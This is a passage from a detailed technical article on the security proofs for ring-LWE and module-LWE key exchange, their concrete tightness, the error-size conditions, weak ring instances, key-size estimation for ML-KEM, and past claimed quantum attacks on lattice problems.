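A lattice is ideal if multiplying any of its points by X, as in the worked example of the key exchange, always gives another point of the lattice. In two dimensions, multiplying by X is a quarter turn, which takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The lattice generated by (3, 1) and (−1, 3) is ideal, and its points form a tilted square grid. The lattice generated by (3, 1) and (−2, 3) is not ideal, because it contains (3, 1) but not (−1, 3).

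The symmetry of these ideal lattices makes some problems easier. One short vector immediately gives n linearly independent vectors of the same length. We can also estimate the length of the shortest vector from the lattice's volume, without finding the vector, to within a factor of √n, which is 32 in 1,024 dimensions. Because that length is easy to estimate, the theorem has to assume that finding a short vector is hard.

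### The exact statement

Lyubashevsky and colleagues prove the theorem for a large family of rings called cyclotomic rings. For the type that the key exchange uses, the conditions are:

- **Ring:** R = Z[X]/(Xⁿ + 1), meaning polynomials with whole-number coefficients and the rule Xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of 2.
- **Modulus:** q is a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 2n, and it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
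- **Error rate:** α < √(log n / n) and αq ≥ ω(√log n), where ω(√log n) stands for any quantity that grows faster than √log n.
- **Approximation factor:** γ = Õ(√n / α), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Under these conditions,

worst-case SVP on ideal lattices of R, with factor γ ≤ decision ring-LWE with modulus q and error rate α

SVP is the shortest vector problem. The sign ≤ means that a quantum computer with a solver for the right-hand problem can solve the left-hand one in polynomial time.

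The error rate measures the width of the errors relative to the modulus, on a scale suited to the ring. Above the upper limit, the errors are so large that the samples look random whatever the secret is. Below the lower limit, the proof no longer works. Between the limits, smaller errors give a weaker guarantee, because they make γ larger and so the lattice problem easier. At the largest permitted error rate, γ is slightly more than n. For n = 1,024, ignoring logarithmic factors, a solution could then be about a thousand times as long as the shortest vector. All these conditions describe growth as n increases, so they don't fix a security level for any one key size.

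The theorem's errors and secrets differ slightly from those in the key exchange. Its errors come from a bell curve with a different width in each direction, and those widths are random and secret. Lyubashevsky and colleagues also prove a version with the same width in every direction, provided the attacker gets only a limited number ℓ of samples and the curve is wider by a factor of (nℓ / log(nℓ))^(1/4). An eavesdropper on the 2014 exchange gets one sample with the server's secret and two with the client's, so ℓ is very small and the factor is about 4.

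The theorem also assumes that the secret is drawn uniformly from all polynomials modulo q, while the key exchange uses a small one. A short calculation removes this difference. It uses one sample (a₀, b₀) to convert every other sample (a, b) into a′ = −a/a₀ and b′ = b + a′·b₀. Since b₀ = a₀·s + e₀ and b = a·s + e, b′ = a′·e₀ + e, which makes (a′, b′) a ring-LWE sample whose secret is the small error e₀. A program that solves ring-LWE with small secrets would therefore also solve it with uniform ones, given one extra sample.

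### From ring-LWE secrets to short vectors

One of the proof's two stages shows that a program that finds ring-LWE secrets could also be used to find short vectors in any ideal lattice. This stage follows the method Regev used for ordinary LWE.

The algorithm begins with a large collection of random lattice points, spread widely enough around the origin that they are easy to generate. Each round replaces the collection with a new one that has at most half the spread, until the points are close enough to the origin to count as short vectors. The starting spread is about 2^(2n) times the length of the lattice's short vectors, so the algorithm takes around 2,000 rounds when n = 1,024.

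The classical half of a round uses the secret-finding program to solve a nearest-point problem in the dual lattice, which consists of all points whose product with every point of the original lattice is a whole number. In one dimension, for example, the dual of the multiples of 5 is the multiples of 1/5.

Suppose the target is 0.61. The nearest dual point is 3/5, which the algorithm has to find. It multiplies the target by a lattice point, say 35, and gets 21.35. Since 35 times 3/5 is exactly 21, this is a whole number plus a small error. Modulo 17, 21.35 becomes 4.35. Dividing 35 by 5 gives 7, so the algorithm has the LWE equation 7s ≈ 4.35 (mod 17), whose secret is s = 3. The lattice point −25 gives another equation, 12s ≈ 1.75 (mod 17). Given enough such equations, the program that solves LWE finds s = 3, which gives the nearest point, 3/5.

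The coefficients 7 and 12 connect the worst case to the average case. If the lattice points are spread widely enough, their coefficients modulo 17 are uniformly random whatever lattice they came from. The program therefore receives typical LWE equations even for the hardest lattice.

The error in the first equation is 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. Lattice points closer to the origin produce smaller errors, so the algorithm can handle targets further from the dual lattice.

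In one dimension, dividing by 5 turns any lattice point into a coefficient. An ideal lattice in n dimensions need not consist of the multiples of a single polynomial, so there may be no such polynomial to divide by. Lyubashevsky and colleagues solved this by using the Chinese remainder theorem to translate points of any ideal lattice into coefficients modulo q while preserving multiplication. They describe this as one of their main technical contributions.

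The other half of the round needs a quantum computer. On an ordinary computer, a nearest-point solver is little help here, because anyone who creates a target by adding an error to a dual point already knows the answer. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of all the dual points, each with errors added, and use the solver to erase the record of which dual point each target came from. A quantum Fourier transform then produces a superposition of points in the original lattice, concentrated closer to the origin, and measuring it gives one point of the new collection. Lyubashevsky and colleagues took this half from Regev almost unchanged.

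The rounds have to stop when the spread is about 1/α times the length of the lattice's short vectors, because a narrower collection would no longer give uniformly random coefficients. A point drawn with that spread is at most √n times as long as the spread. Multiplying 1/α by √n gives the factor √n / α in the theorem.

### From telling samples apart to finding the secret

The TLS proof needs more than this, because it assumes that an attacker can't distinguish ring-LWE samples from random ones. The remaining stage shows that a program that can distinguish them could be used to find the secret. This stage runs entirely on an ordinary computer.

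With n = 4 and q = 17, the polynomial X⁴ + 1 is zero modulo 17 at 2, 8, 9 and 15. A polynomial's values at these four points determine its four coefficients. For example, 1 + X has the values 3, 9, 10 and 16. Polynomials also add and multiply value by value, so the condition on the modulus lets an attacker work on the secret one value at a time. The errors have small coefficients, but their values at these points need not be small, so the separate values don't simply give easy equations.

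To find the secret's value at one point, the algorithm tries each of the 17 possibilities. For each sample (a, b), it picks a random number v, adds v to a's value at that point, and adds v times the guess to b's value there. If the guess is right, the altered pair is still a valid ring-LWE sample, but if it is wrong, b's value at that point becomes random. The distinguishing program can therefore identify the right guess, provided its answers depend on that point. Finding all four values this way takes at most 68 guesses, while trying every possible secret could take 83,521. For NewHope's parameters, each value takes at most 12,289 guesses.

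The program may not respond to every point, since it is known only to separate fully valid samples from fully random ones. The proof gets round this by starting with fully valid samples and making the values random one at a time until all of them are. The program behaves differently at the two ends of this sequence, so its behaviour must change at some step between them. The guessing method works at the point whose value became random in that step.

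This gives one value of the secret. To find the others, the algorithm replaces X by X³, X⁵ or X⁷ throughout the samples. For example, 1 + X becomes 1 + X³, whose value at 2 is 9, the value that 1 + X has at 8. Each replacement moves a different value to the point where guessing works. It only reorders the coefficients and reverses some signs, so the errors stay small. Once the algorithm has all the values, it can compute the secret.

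### Why a quantum reduction is useful

Because half of each round is quantum, a successful attack on ring-LWE would give a quantum algorithm for ideal lattice problems, not a classical one. The proof holds even if nobody builds a quantum computer, because the algorithm only has to exist as a mathematical description.

The drawback is that the proof has to assume the lattice problem is hard for quantum computers, not only for classical ones. If someone found a fast quantum algorithm for the problem but no fast classical one, the theorem would no longer support the security of ring-LWE, even against an attacker with a classical computer. This hardly matters for recorded traffic, where a developer has to rely on quantum hardness anyway.

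Cryptographers later removed the quantum step for ordinary LWE. Regev (2009), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, called removing it a main open question. Peikert found a classical reduction in 2009 for a different range of parameters, and Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, in *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, extended the result to moduli that grow only polynomially.

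Those classical proofs start from the problem of estimating the length of the shortest vector. This problem is easy in ideal lattices, so a similar proof would not be evidence that ring-LWE is hard. Lyubashevsky and colleagues point out that the classical half of the round in their proof is itself a classical reduction, but from a less standard problem in which the solver already has some fairly short vectors.

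### What a worst-case guarantee means for a random key

Miklós Ajtai proved the first result of this kind in 1996. Li and colleagues outline his reduction from the problem of finding a short basis for any lattice to the short integer solution problem, which is to find a small combination of random vectors that adds up to zero modulo q. Ajtai's result gave a secure hash function, and Regev's gave public-key encryption.

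The theorem matters to developers because a server cannot test whether its random key is weak. It implies that weak keys can't make up a noticeable share of all keys unless short vectors are easy to find in every ideal lattice of the ring. Even an attack that worked on one key in a million would be enough to solve the lattice problem, because the reduction can turn a problem into a fresh random one and try again until the attack succeeds.

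Some individual keys are still weak. If every coefficient of the server's secret were zero, its public message would contain only the error, and an eavesdropper would see this at once. With the 2014 parameters, the probability of an all-zero secret is about 2^−3072, and the theorem allows for exceptions this rare.

RSA has no such guarantee. A random number makes a useless key, since half of all whole numbers are even, so the software has to choose two large primes and multiply them. Some products of primes are weak too. For example, 8,051 is easy to factor because its primes, 83 and 97, are close together. 90² − 8,051 is 49, or 7², so the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. The same method works on a key of any length if its primes are close enough. Rules for generating RSA keys therefore exclude certain pairs of primes, and engineers have to trust that the rules cover every weak case.

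The guarantee applies only to keys generated as the theorem describes. The public polynomial must be random, so the theorem doesn't cover one that somebody has secretly built from polynomials with small coefficients, the danger Alkim and colleagues raised about fixed polynomials. It also doesn't cover keys made with a predictable random number generator.

### Other rings, moduli and lattices

Regev's 2005 theorem for ordinary LWE assumes only that short vectors are hard to find in general lattices. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (Aggarwal, Brakerski and colleagues, 2022) gives an approximation factor of about n^1.5 for Regev's encryption scheme and about n² for Peikert's classical version. This assumption is safer than the one behind ring-LWE, because any algorithm that works on all lattices also works on ideal ones, but the reverse may not hold. FrodoKEM uses larger messages so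 that it can rely on the safer assumption.

In *Efficient Public Key Encryption Based on Ideal Lattices*, Stehlé, Steinfeld, Tanaka and Xagawa independently reached a result close to the 2010 theorem of Lyubashevsky and colleagues. They had to assume that the lattice problem takes exponential time even on a quantum computer, because they had no counterpart to the stage that turns a distinguishing program into a secret-finding one. The 2010 theorem requires only that the problem take more than polynomial time.

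For n = 1,024, the 2010 theorem requires a prime modulus that leaves remainder 1 on division by 2,048. NewHope's modulus, 12,289, meets both conditions. The modulus of the 2014 exchange, 2³² − 1, meets neither, because it is divisible by 3 and leaves remainder 2,047. The 2010 theorem alone therefore does not cover that exchange, though this does not suggest that an attack exists. Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé later extended the result to essentially any modulus, but their version requires somewhat larger errors.

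Langlois and Stehlé also proved that module-LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM, is at least as hard as finding short vectors in the worst case in module lattices. This is the version of the proof that matters most for current TLS connections. A point in a module lattice is a list of polynomials, and multiplying every polynomial on the list by X gives another point of the lattice. The lattice is an ideal lattice when each list has one polynomial, and an ordinary lattice with no special symmetry when each list has many polynomials of a single coefficient each. ML-KEM lies between these two cases.

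In *Pseudorandomness of Ring-LWE for Any Ring and Modulus*, Peikert, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz (2020) removed the remaining restrictions with a reduction that works for the ring of integers in any number field and any modulus that is large enough relative to the errors. It goes directly from the lattice problem to distinguishing ring-LWE samples from random ones, without recovering the secret value by value.

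The algorithm uses the distinguishing program to detect changes in the distance between a target near a lattice and the nearest lattice point. It produces LWE samples whose errors are proportional to that distance and counts how often the program accepts them as genuine. Then it moves the target slightly and counts again. If the change in the count indicates a shorter distance, the algorithm keeps the new position. Otherwise, it returns to the previous one.

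When the target is already very close, the program may accept nearly everything, so a small move doesn't visibly change its acceptance rate. The algorithm therefore enlarges the errors by various factors until the acceptance rate falls. In the ring version, it corrects each of the n coordinates separately. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method also tightens the approximation factor by about the fourth root of n, which is nearly 6 for n = 1,024.

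Peikert and colleagues caution that their result doesn't indicate which ring to choose. Nobody has proved in general that problems on ideal lattices are as hard in one ring as in another. Engineers pick Xⁿ + 1 because the arithmetic is fast and the errors behave well, but they have to assume that the extra symmetry doesn't help an attacker.

### Which way the implication runs

The theorem turns an attack on ring-LWE into an attack on ideal lattices, but not the reverse. So someone could solve the ideal-lattice problem and still be unable to read a recorded connection.

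Ring-LWE and the ideal-lattice problem involve different lattices. An eavesdropper who has a and b can look for three small polynomials x, y and z for which a·x + y + b·z is zero modulo q. The secret and the error give one solution, x = s, y = e and z = −1, because a·s + e = b. In the worked example with n = 4, this solution is (1, 1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0, 0), and its length as a vector of twelve numbers is only about 2.6. All such triples form a module lattice, which has 3,072 dimensions when n = 1,024. A method for ideal lattices takes lattices of single polynomials as input, and nobody has found a way to convert the triples into that form. Peikert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even a perfect solver for short vectors in ideal lattices was not known to break ring-LWE.

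Unlike ring-LWE, module-LWE has a reduction with a known converse. Langlois and Stehlé showed that a good enough algorithm for module lattices would break module-LWE. Falsifying ML-KEM's lattice assumption with a small enough approximation factor would therefore threaten the key exchange as well as the proof.

Easy ideal lattices also don't weaken the theorem as long as some hard ones remain, because it requires hardness only in the worst case. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On the ideal shortest vector problem over random rational primes*, found many easy ones in the rings that cryptographers use. One example is the lattice of all polynomials of the form 5·f + (X⁵¹² + 2)·g in 1,024 dimensions. Its shortest vector, X⁵¹² + 2, has length √5 and can be read off the description. Pan and colleagues prove that a similar shortcut exists for every prime ideal (the counterpart of a prime number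 among ideals) containing a prime number that leaves remainder 3 or 5 on division by 8. Such lattices are common if one picks the prime number at random, but rare if one picks the ideals at random by volume.

The following table gives the consequences of several possible discoveries.

| Discovery | Breaks ring-LWE? | Effect on the 2010 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A fast method for some ideal lattices | No | None |
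| A fast quantum method for all ideal lattices, but only with a very large approximation factor | No | None |
| A fast quantum method for all ideal lattices, with the theorem's factor | Not by itself | The guarantee becomes empty |
| A fast method for module lattices, with a small enough factor | Yes | Empty, since ideal lattices are the simplest module lattices |
| A fast method for ring-LWE | Yes | Empty, since it would also solve the ideal-lattice problem on a quantum computer |

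In the third case, the theorem would still be true, but its condition would be false, so nothing would follow from it. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) distinguishes solving a problem that a proof assumes is hard from attacking the scheme itself. It also describes earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices whose approximation factors grow roughly like e^√n. These fall under the second case, because the theorem's factors grow only like a power of n. Fernandez finished the survey on 28 October 2026, a month before the quantum algorithm of 30 November.

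If the guarantee became empty, confidence in ring-LWE would depend, as it always has for RSA, on how long and how hard people had tried to break it directly. Ideal lattices have had less of that scrutiny than factoring. In 2010 Lyubashevsky and colleagues wrote that they had tried to use the tools of their proof to attack ideal lattices and had made no significant progress. They added that it was probably too early to be very confident in the security of these lattices, because cryptographers had only recently begun to use them.

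## What the proof says about real key sizes

The 2010 theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, but a connection uses a single value of n, which was 1,024 in the 2014 exchange. A function that eventually becomes larger than another can still be much smaller at that value. For example, 2^(n/100) overtakes n^10 only at about n = 13,750, and at n = 1,024 the first is about 1,200 while the second is 2^100.

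To get a security level for a particular key size, we have to count the work that the reduction adds. Suppose the reduction must run an attack on the key exchange 2^20 times to solve a lattice problem, and nobody can solve that problem in fewer than 2^148 operations. Then every attack takes at least 2^128 operations, because 2^20 runs of a faster one would solve the lattice problem in fewer than 2^148. If the reduction has to run the attack 2^200 times, the theorem doesn't rule out any attack, because even with a one-operation attack the reduction would take more than 2^148 operations.

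Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, measures this loss by the tightness gap:

gap = (T_R × p_O) / (p_R × T_O)

The tightness gap is (T_R/p_R)/(T_O/p_O), where T is running time, p is the probability of success, R is the reduction and O is the attack it calls. Running time is divided by p because a program that succeeds one time in a million has to run about a million times. A reduction is tight if the gap is close to 1.

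The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein points out in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) that elliptic curves have a very tight reduction of this kind. Like Regev's shift of an LWE secret, it moves the secret by a random amount, solves the shifted problem, and moves the answer back. It calls the solver once and keeps the curve the same size. But it gives no protection against Shor's algorithm, because a tight reduction is useful only if the problem it starts from is hard.

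### The loss in the ring-LWE reduction

Koblitz, Samajder and colleagues (2022) did this accounting for the 2010 theorem in *Concrete Analysis of Approximate Ideal-SIVP to Decision Ring-LWE Reduction*. They wrote the reduction as a chain of algorithms, each calling the next, with the last calling the program that distinguishes ring-LWE samples from random ones. They tracked the running time, success probability and approximation factor along the chain, and concluded that the tightness gap is "so great as to vitiate any meaningful security guarantee".

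Koblitz and colleagues' finding about the approximation factor is as damaging as the gap. The factor is slightly more than n in the asymptotic statement, or about 2^10 for n = 1,024. The concrete factor depends on the attacker's advantage, and they calculate the following values for the same n.

| Attacker's advantage | Approximation factor, at least | Rough cost of solving the lattice problem, at most |
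|---|---|---|
| 2^−25 | 2^30 | 2^34 |
| 2^−50 | 2^42.5 | 2^24 |
| 2^−128 | 2^81.5 | 2^12 |

The factor grows because a program with a small advantage needs many samples to give reliable answers. An advantage of δ takes about 1/δ² samples, and the version of the theorem with equal error widths in every direction widens the errors by roughly the fourth root of the number of samples. Every two bits of lost advantage therefore add one bit to the factor. As the factor rises, the lattice problem takes less computation to solve, because a solver may return longer vectors. An ordinary computer could do 2^34 operations in well under an hour, so an attack on ring-LWE would only show how to solve a lattice problem that was already easy.

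The analysis also requires a modulus of at least 2^37 in the second row and 2^76 in the third, but the 2014 exchange uses a modulus just under 2^32, and ML-KEM uses one below 2^12. Koblitz and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to run the quantum half of the reduction in the foreseeable future, but the theorem holds even if no one can.

For ordinary LWE, Gärtner gives the running time of Regev's reduction as about q × n^10 × T/ε³, ignoring constants, where T is the attack's running time and ε is its success probability. For n = 1,024 and NewHope's modulus q = 12,289, if an attack takes 2^128 operations and always succeeds, the reduction takes about 2^242 operations. If the attack takes one step and succeeds with probability 2^−128, the reduction takes about 2^498.

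These numbers have to be compared with the work needed to attack the lattice problem directly. Designers use a rule, summarised by Aggarwal and colleagues, that finding a vector within a factor n^k of the shortest takes about 2^(0.29n/(2k+1)) operations. For n = 1,024 that is 2^297 operations for the shortest vector and only 2^74 for the factor n^1.5 in Regev's theorem. The rule omits smaller terms, so the true number of operations at this size is lower. Even a perfectly tight reduction would therefore not give 128-bit security at n = 1,024.

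### Parameters that the reduction does support

Gärtner designed an ordinary LWE encryption scheme, similar to FrodoKEM, that is large enough for the theorem to guarantee its security. Its 128-bit target covers only an eavesdropper trying to recover a random message. The scheme needs n ≈ 35,800, compared with about 1,000 for schemes in use. Letting the width of the errors vary simplifies one step of the reduction and lowers n to about 29,900. Even if the reduction's running time were ignored, n would still have to be about 9,400 because of the approximation factor.

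Gärtner's scheme has an advantage over ordinary ones because nobody can break it without a large improvement in lattice algorithms. ML-KEM could in principle be broken by a method that has nothing to do with lattices. Gärtner says the result doesn't suggest that current schemes are insecure, but that worst-case reductions give no reason to believe that those schemes have a minimum level of security.

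An earlier master's thesis, Gates (2018), selected parameters from the reduction and got much more encouraging results. Chris Peikert later cited it for the claim that dimensions of 1,460 or 1,870 could suffice. Gärtner found that Gates had treated the approximate lattice problem as if it were as hard as the exact one, which greatly overstates its difficulty at these approximation factors. Gates had already written that the reduction gives no meaningful concrete assurance for the parameters in use.

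Better reductions could narrow the difference. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that the best lattice attacks take exponential time, so a reduction can also take exponential time if its exponent is smaller. With that allowance, they cut Regev's factor from about n^1.5 to about n. By the designers' rule, this raises the work needed to solve the lattice problem at n = 1,024 from 2^74 to 2^99. However, the reduction itself takes longer to run, and the result is still asymptotic.

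Aggarwal, Leong and Veliche proved a nearly tight link between LWE and lattice problems by measuring how likely a polynomial-time program is to succeed, rather than how long a program needs to succeed reliably. An adversary with a recording and years of computing time isn't limited to polynomial-time programs, so a developer worried about recorded traffic still needs the bound on running time.

### Does a loose theorem count as evidence?

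During NIST's competition, Bernstein (2021), in *Looseness, security risks, and LWR vs. LWE*, urged NIST to mark down submissions that advertised loose worst-case theorems. None of these submissions had calculated the loss and chosen parameters to make up for it. Bernstein argued that they were in effect advertising a theorem about large keys and speed measurements for small ones under the same name. He also cited MQDSS, a signature scheme in the competition that had a loose proof and keys that weren't enlarged to compensate, and that was broken.

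Peikert, who worked on FrodoKEM, replied in the same discussion that the theorem was never meant to set key sizes. FrodoKEM's designers used it to choose which problem to build on, then chose the sizes from the best known attacks. Their specification describes such reductions as something to "help guide the search for cryptographically hard problems". Attackers have found shortcuts in many proposed lattice problems that lacked a worst-case theorem. LWE has a theorem and has survived heavy scrutiny, including at sizes the theorem doesn't reach.

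This history is evidence that LWE is strong, but it's hard to say how much the theorem contributed. Peikert also says that the theorem is the reason so many researchers concentrated on LWE. LWE may look strong partly because so many people have failed to break it, in which case the theorem helped by drawing them to the problem.

Peikert replied to the MQDSS example that reductions can lose running time or success probability, and that only the second kind of loss had led to real attacks. An attacker on MQDSS could query a hash function repeatedly until the rare event that made the proof loose occurred. An attacker on LWE gets one random instance and has nothing to query. The reduction from lattice problems to LWE loses a great deal of running time but very little success probability. Bernstein objected that this wasn't a general criterion stated in advance, and that picking distinctions after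 seeing which schemes had failed invites error. Neither gave a case in which a loss of running time alone had led to a break.

Peikert also suggested ways to tighten the reduction. Realistic attackers find the secret, so the reduction could skip the stage that turns a distinguishing program into a secret-finding one. They also work at least as well when the errors are narrower than expected, so it could skip the step that gets the error width exactly right, which considerably loosens the reduction. Peikert thought these changes might give meaningful bounds for some FrodoKEM parameters, though the reduction would start from a less standard lattice problem. Two years later, Gärtner did not expect that approach to support much smaller parameters than his own.

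The proof that bases ML-KEM's security on module-LWE has a separate loss. PQShield (2026), in a report for the Japanese cryptography evaluation project CRYPTREC, describes this proof as tight against classical attackers when the hash functions are modeled as random. It is looser against quantum attackers, though PQShield considers it sufficient. The cr.yp.to blog objects that Kyber's documentation never gives a figure for the quantum loss.

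Such a gap has already mattered once. According to the blog, an attacker who collects 2^40 ciphertexts under a single FrodoKEM-640 key can decrypt one of them with a large but feasible computation. FrodoKEM's designers then renamed that version "ephemeral" and published a revised one. If a server generates a new key for each connection, an attacker never gets close to 2^40 ciphertexts under one key.

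### Errors smaller than the theorem allows

The theorem also requires a minimum error size that deployed schemes don't meet. For ordinary LWE, *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling* (2024) gives a minimum width on the order of √n. For ring-LWE, the errors in the coefficients must be somewhat larger than √n. The stated ring-LWE condition, that αq grows slightly faster than √log n, looks milder because it uses a scale suited to the ring, where a coefficient counts for only 1/√n of its size.

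| Scheme | Coefficients in the secret, n | √n | Standard deviation of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 exchange | 1,024 | 32 | 3.2 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | 640 | 25 | 2.8 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 1,344 | 37 | 1.4 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 512 | 23 | 1.2 for the key, 1.0 for some of the sender's errors |
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 28 | 1.0 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.0 |

The errors in the 2014 exchange are about ten times smaller than the proof requires, and those in ML-KEM are about 20 to 30 times smaller. Even FrodoKEM, a deliberately cautious design, uses errors well below the required size. It relies on a single classical step of Regev's reduction, which allows smaller errors but starts from the less standard lattice problem that Peikert mentioned.

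Kyber's designers chose their errors for other reasons, balancing the difficulty of attacks against the rate of decryption failures. Their third-round specification, CRYSTALS (2021), explains why they raised the noise parameter of the smallest version from 2 to 3. Decryption failures were rarer than necessary, and "there were requests to increase the Core-SVP hardness of this parameter set". Core-SVP hardness is an estimate of how much computation lattice attacks need. The designers left some of the sender's errors at the old level because rounding the ciphertext to save space also adds noise.

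Other reductions do allow small, bounded errors. Fernandez mentions one for module-LWE, by Boudgoust, Jeudy, Roux-Langlois and Wen, that holds under conditions on the other parameters. An auditor relying on such a theorem has to check each condition against the parameters of the scheme in use.

### Weak instances of ring-LWE

Ring-LWE with small errors can be insecure in some rings. *Provably Weak Instances of Ring-LWE* (Elias, Lauter and colleagues, 2015) constructs rings in which an ordinary computer can tell ring-LWE samples from random data. The attack is easiest to follow with n = 4 and q = 17, where X⁴ + 1 is zero modulo 17 at X = 2.

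At X = 2, an error with coefficients −1, 0 or 1 has the value e₀ + 2e₁ + 4e₂ + 8e₃, which can be any number modulo 17. An attacker who guesses the secret's value there can't tell from the remaining error whether the guess is right. If a designer instead writes the same polynomials in powers of Y = X − 1 and draws small errors in those coordinates, then Y = 1 at X = 2, and the error's value is e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃, which lies between −4 and 4. Any guess that leaves an error outside this range is wrong. A wrong guess passes this test on each sample with probability 9/17, so after 20 samples almost certainly only the right guess is left.

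With a larger modulus, each sample rules out a larger share of wrong guesses. With n = 1,024, a modulus of 2^31 − 1 and errors like those of the 2014 exchange, the sum of the error coefficients stays within about 200 of zero, out of roughly two billion possible values. One sample rules out all but a few hundred wrong guesses, and a second rules out the rest. Trying every guess is slow but feasible. Elias and colleagues reported an attack at this size that took about 13 hours.

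The theorem does not cover the rewritten version of X⁴ + 1 because its errors have the wrong shape. The theorem requires errors drawn according to the geometry of the ring, and errors that are small when written in powers of Y are badly distorted in that geometry. In the other weak examples, the ring is stretched, and errors of ordinary size are too narrow compared with its longer directions. The theorem of Peikert and colleagues covers all number fields, including these, but only for errors above a minimum width. If the weak instances met that minimum, Elias and colleagues would have found a quantum method for computing short vectors in every ideal lattice of those rings.

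Elias and colleagues say the 2014 parameters "would certainly be vulnerable" in a badly chosen ring. The actual exchange uses Xⁿ + 1 in the usual coordinates, which is immune to this kind of attack. The powers of any root of Xⁿ + 1 modulo a prime take 2n steps to return to 1, so the error's terms don't combine into a few small sums. ML-KEM's polynomial, X²⁵⁶ + 1, has no roots modulo 3,329, so an attacker has none to try.

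ML-KEM and the weak instances all have errors smaller than the theorem's minimum, but the attack works on only some of them. Evidence about the security of any scheme below that minimum has to come from attempts to attack it.

### How designers set key sizes

Designers choose key sizes by estimating what the best known attack would cost. For the usual attack, they go through these steps:

1. Turn the public key into a lattice that contains an unusually short vector made of the secret and the error, like the lattice of triples (s, e, −1) for ring-LWE.
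2. Suppose the attacker improves the lattice's basis with block reduction, which repeatedly finds shortest vectors in smaller lattices of some dimension β. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take much longer.
3. Calculate the smallest β at which the hidden vector would show up.
4. Estimate the cost of a shortest-vector search in dimension β.

The Core-SVP method, which NewHope's designers introduced, estimates that a single search takes 2^(0.292β) operations and leaves out everything else, including the many repetitions and the memory. For Kyber's smallest version, β is about 400, which gives 2^118. Bernstein (2020), in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported that the third-round submission used this figure and asked whether it was correct under Core-SVP. The 2^118 figure counts the rounding noise as part of the error.

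| | Core-SVP estimate, classical | Standard NIST set for comparison | Gates for a classical key search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^118 | AES-128 | 2^143 |
| ML-KEM-768 | about 2^182 | AES-192 | 2^207 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | about 2^256 | AES-256 | 2^272 |

The second and fourth columns are in different units. Each Core-SVP operation works on vectors with hundreds of coordinates and takes many gates, so 2^118 operations may well require more than 2^143 gates. For a quantum attacker, the Core-SVP exponent falls by about a tenth, to roughly 107 for ML-KEM-512.

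Specialists disagree about how to convert the estimates into gates. MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption and information security centre, published an improved attack in 2022 and calculated that it took Kyber below NIST's thresholds. PQShield's March 2026 report uses both MATZOV's model and Core-SVP, and concludes that all three ML-KEM versions meet or exceed their targets. Memory is one source of uncertainty, because the fastest shortest-vector searches fill enormous tables, and an estimate rises if it includes the work of accessing them. In *Structure of memory access in sieving*, Bernstein expects further study to reduce the amount added for memory access.

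An attacker may also be able to exploit the module structure. Kyber's designers treated module-LWE as ordinary LWE and left open whether module-based lattice reduction gives an advantage. Ducas, Engelberts and de Perthuis have since analysed that question for typical lattices. PQShield found no structured attack that beats the generic ones for ML-KEM. The cr.yp.to blog cites a February 2026 paper, *On the concrete hardness gap between MLWE and LWE*, whose method uses the structure to save a few bits in attacks on ML-KEM.

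Estimates of this kind have tended to fall. A scheme published in 2010 with dimension 256 was claimed to take about 2^150 operations to break, and according to the blog, a series of papers brought that figure far down, a few bits at a time. Two more papers claimed savings of a few bits in October and December 2025. Losing a few bits hardly matters for weights that need only a few years of secrecy. For data that must stay secret for decades, it is a reason to choose ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024, which add about a kilobyte or two to each connection. All of these estimates predate the quantum algorithm of 30 November 2026.

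## Published attacks on the underlying lattice problems

Three times between April 2024 and August 2026, a researcher announced a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind these key exchanges, and each time other researchers found a fatal error. The algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 is slower than those three would have been, but it comes with a computer-checked proof.

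### Three false alarms

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE when the modulus is large enough compared with the errors. Combined with Regev's reduction, which turns an LWE solver into a solver for worst-case lattice problems, the algorithm would approximate short vectors in every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. No subexponential quantum algorithm was previously known for this problem with any polynomial approximation factor. Cryptographers cite Regev's reduction as a reason for confidence, but it made the announcement more alarming because it extended the claimed attack from LWE to all lattices.

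Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen did not know how to repair it and withdrew the result. ML-KEM would have been safe from the method anyway, because its modulus is too small relative to its errors.

The second announcement, Ming-Xing Luo's *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* (2026), presented a quantum attack on ML-KEM and related schemes on 17 May 2026. By 25 May two cryptographers had confirmed fatal flaws, according to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026). Daniel Apon, who used to work at NIST, noted that the attack computes something that depends only on the public matrix, so the result is the same for every secret. In the worked example of the ring-LWE exchange, this would be like trying to find s from a without looking at b. Thomas Espitau added that the algorithm outputs a single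 polynomial, whereas the problem it was meant to solve requires a short list of them.

The third came from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services and concerned the dihedral coset problem, which asks a quantum computer to find a hidden shift s. The computer receives many small quantum states, each combining two numbers, x and x + s, on a clock with N hours. The number x changes from state to state, but s stays the same. On a twelve-hour clock with s = 5, one state might combine 2 and 7, and another 9 and 2. Subtracting the two numbers in a state would give s, but measuring the state gives only one of them, at random.

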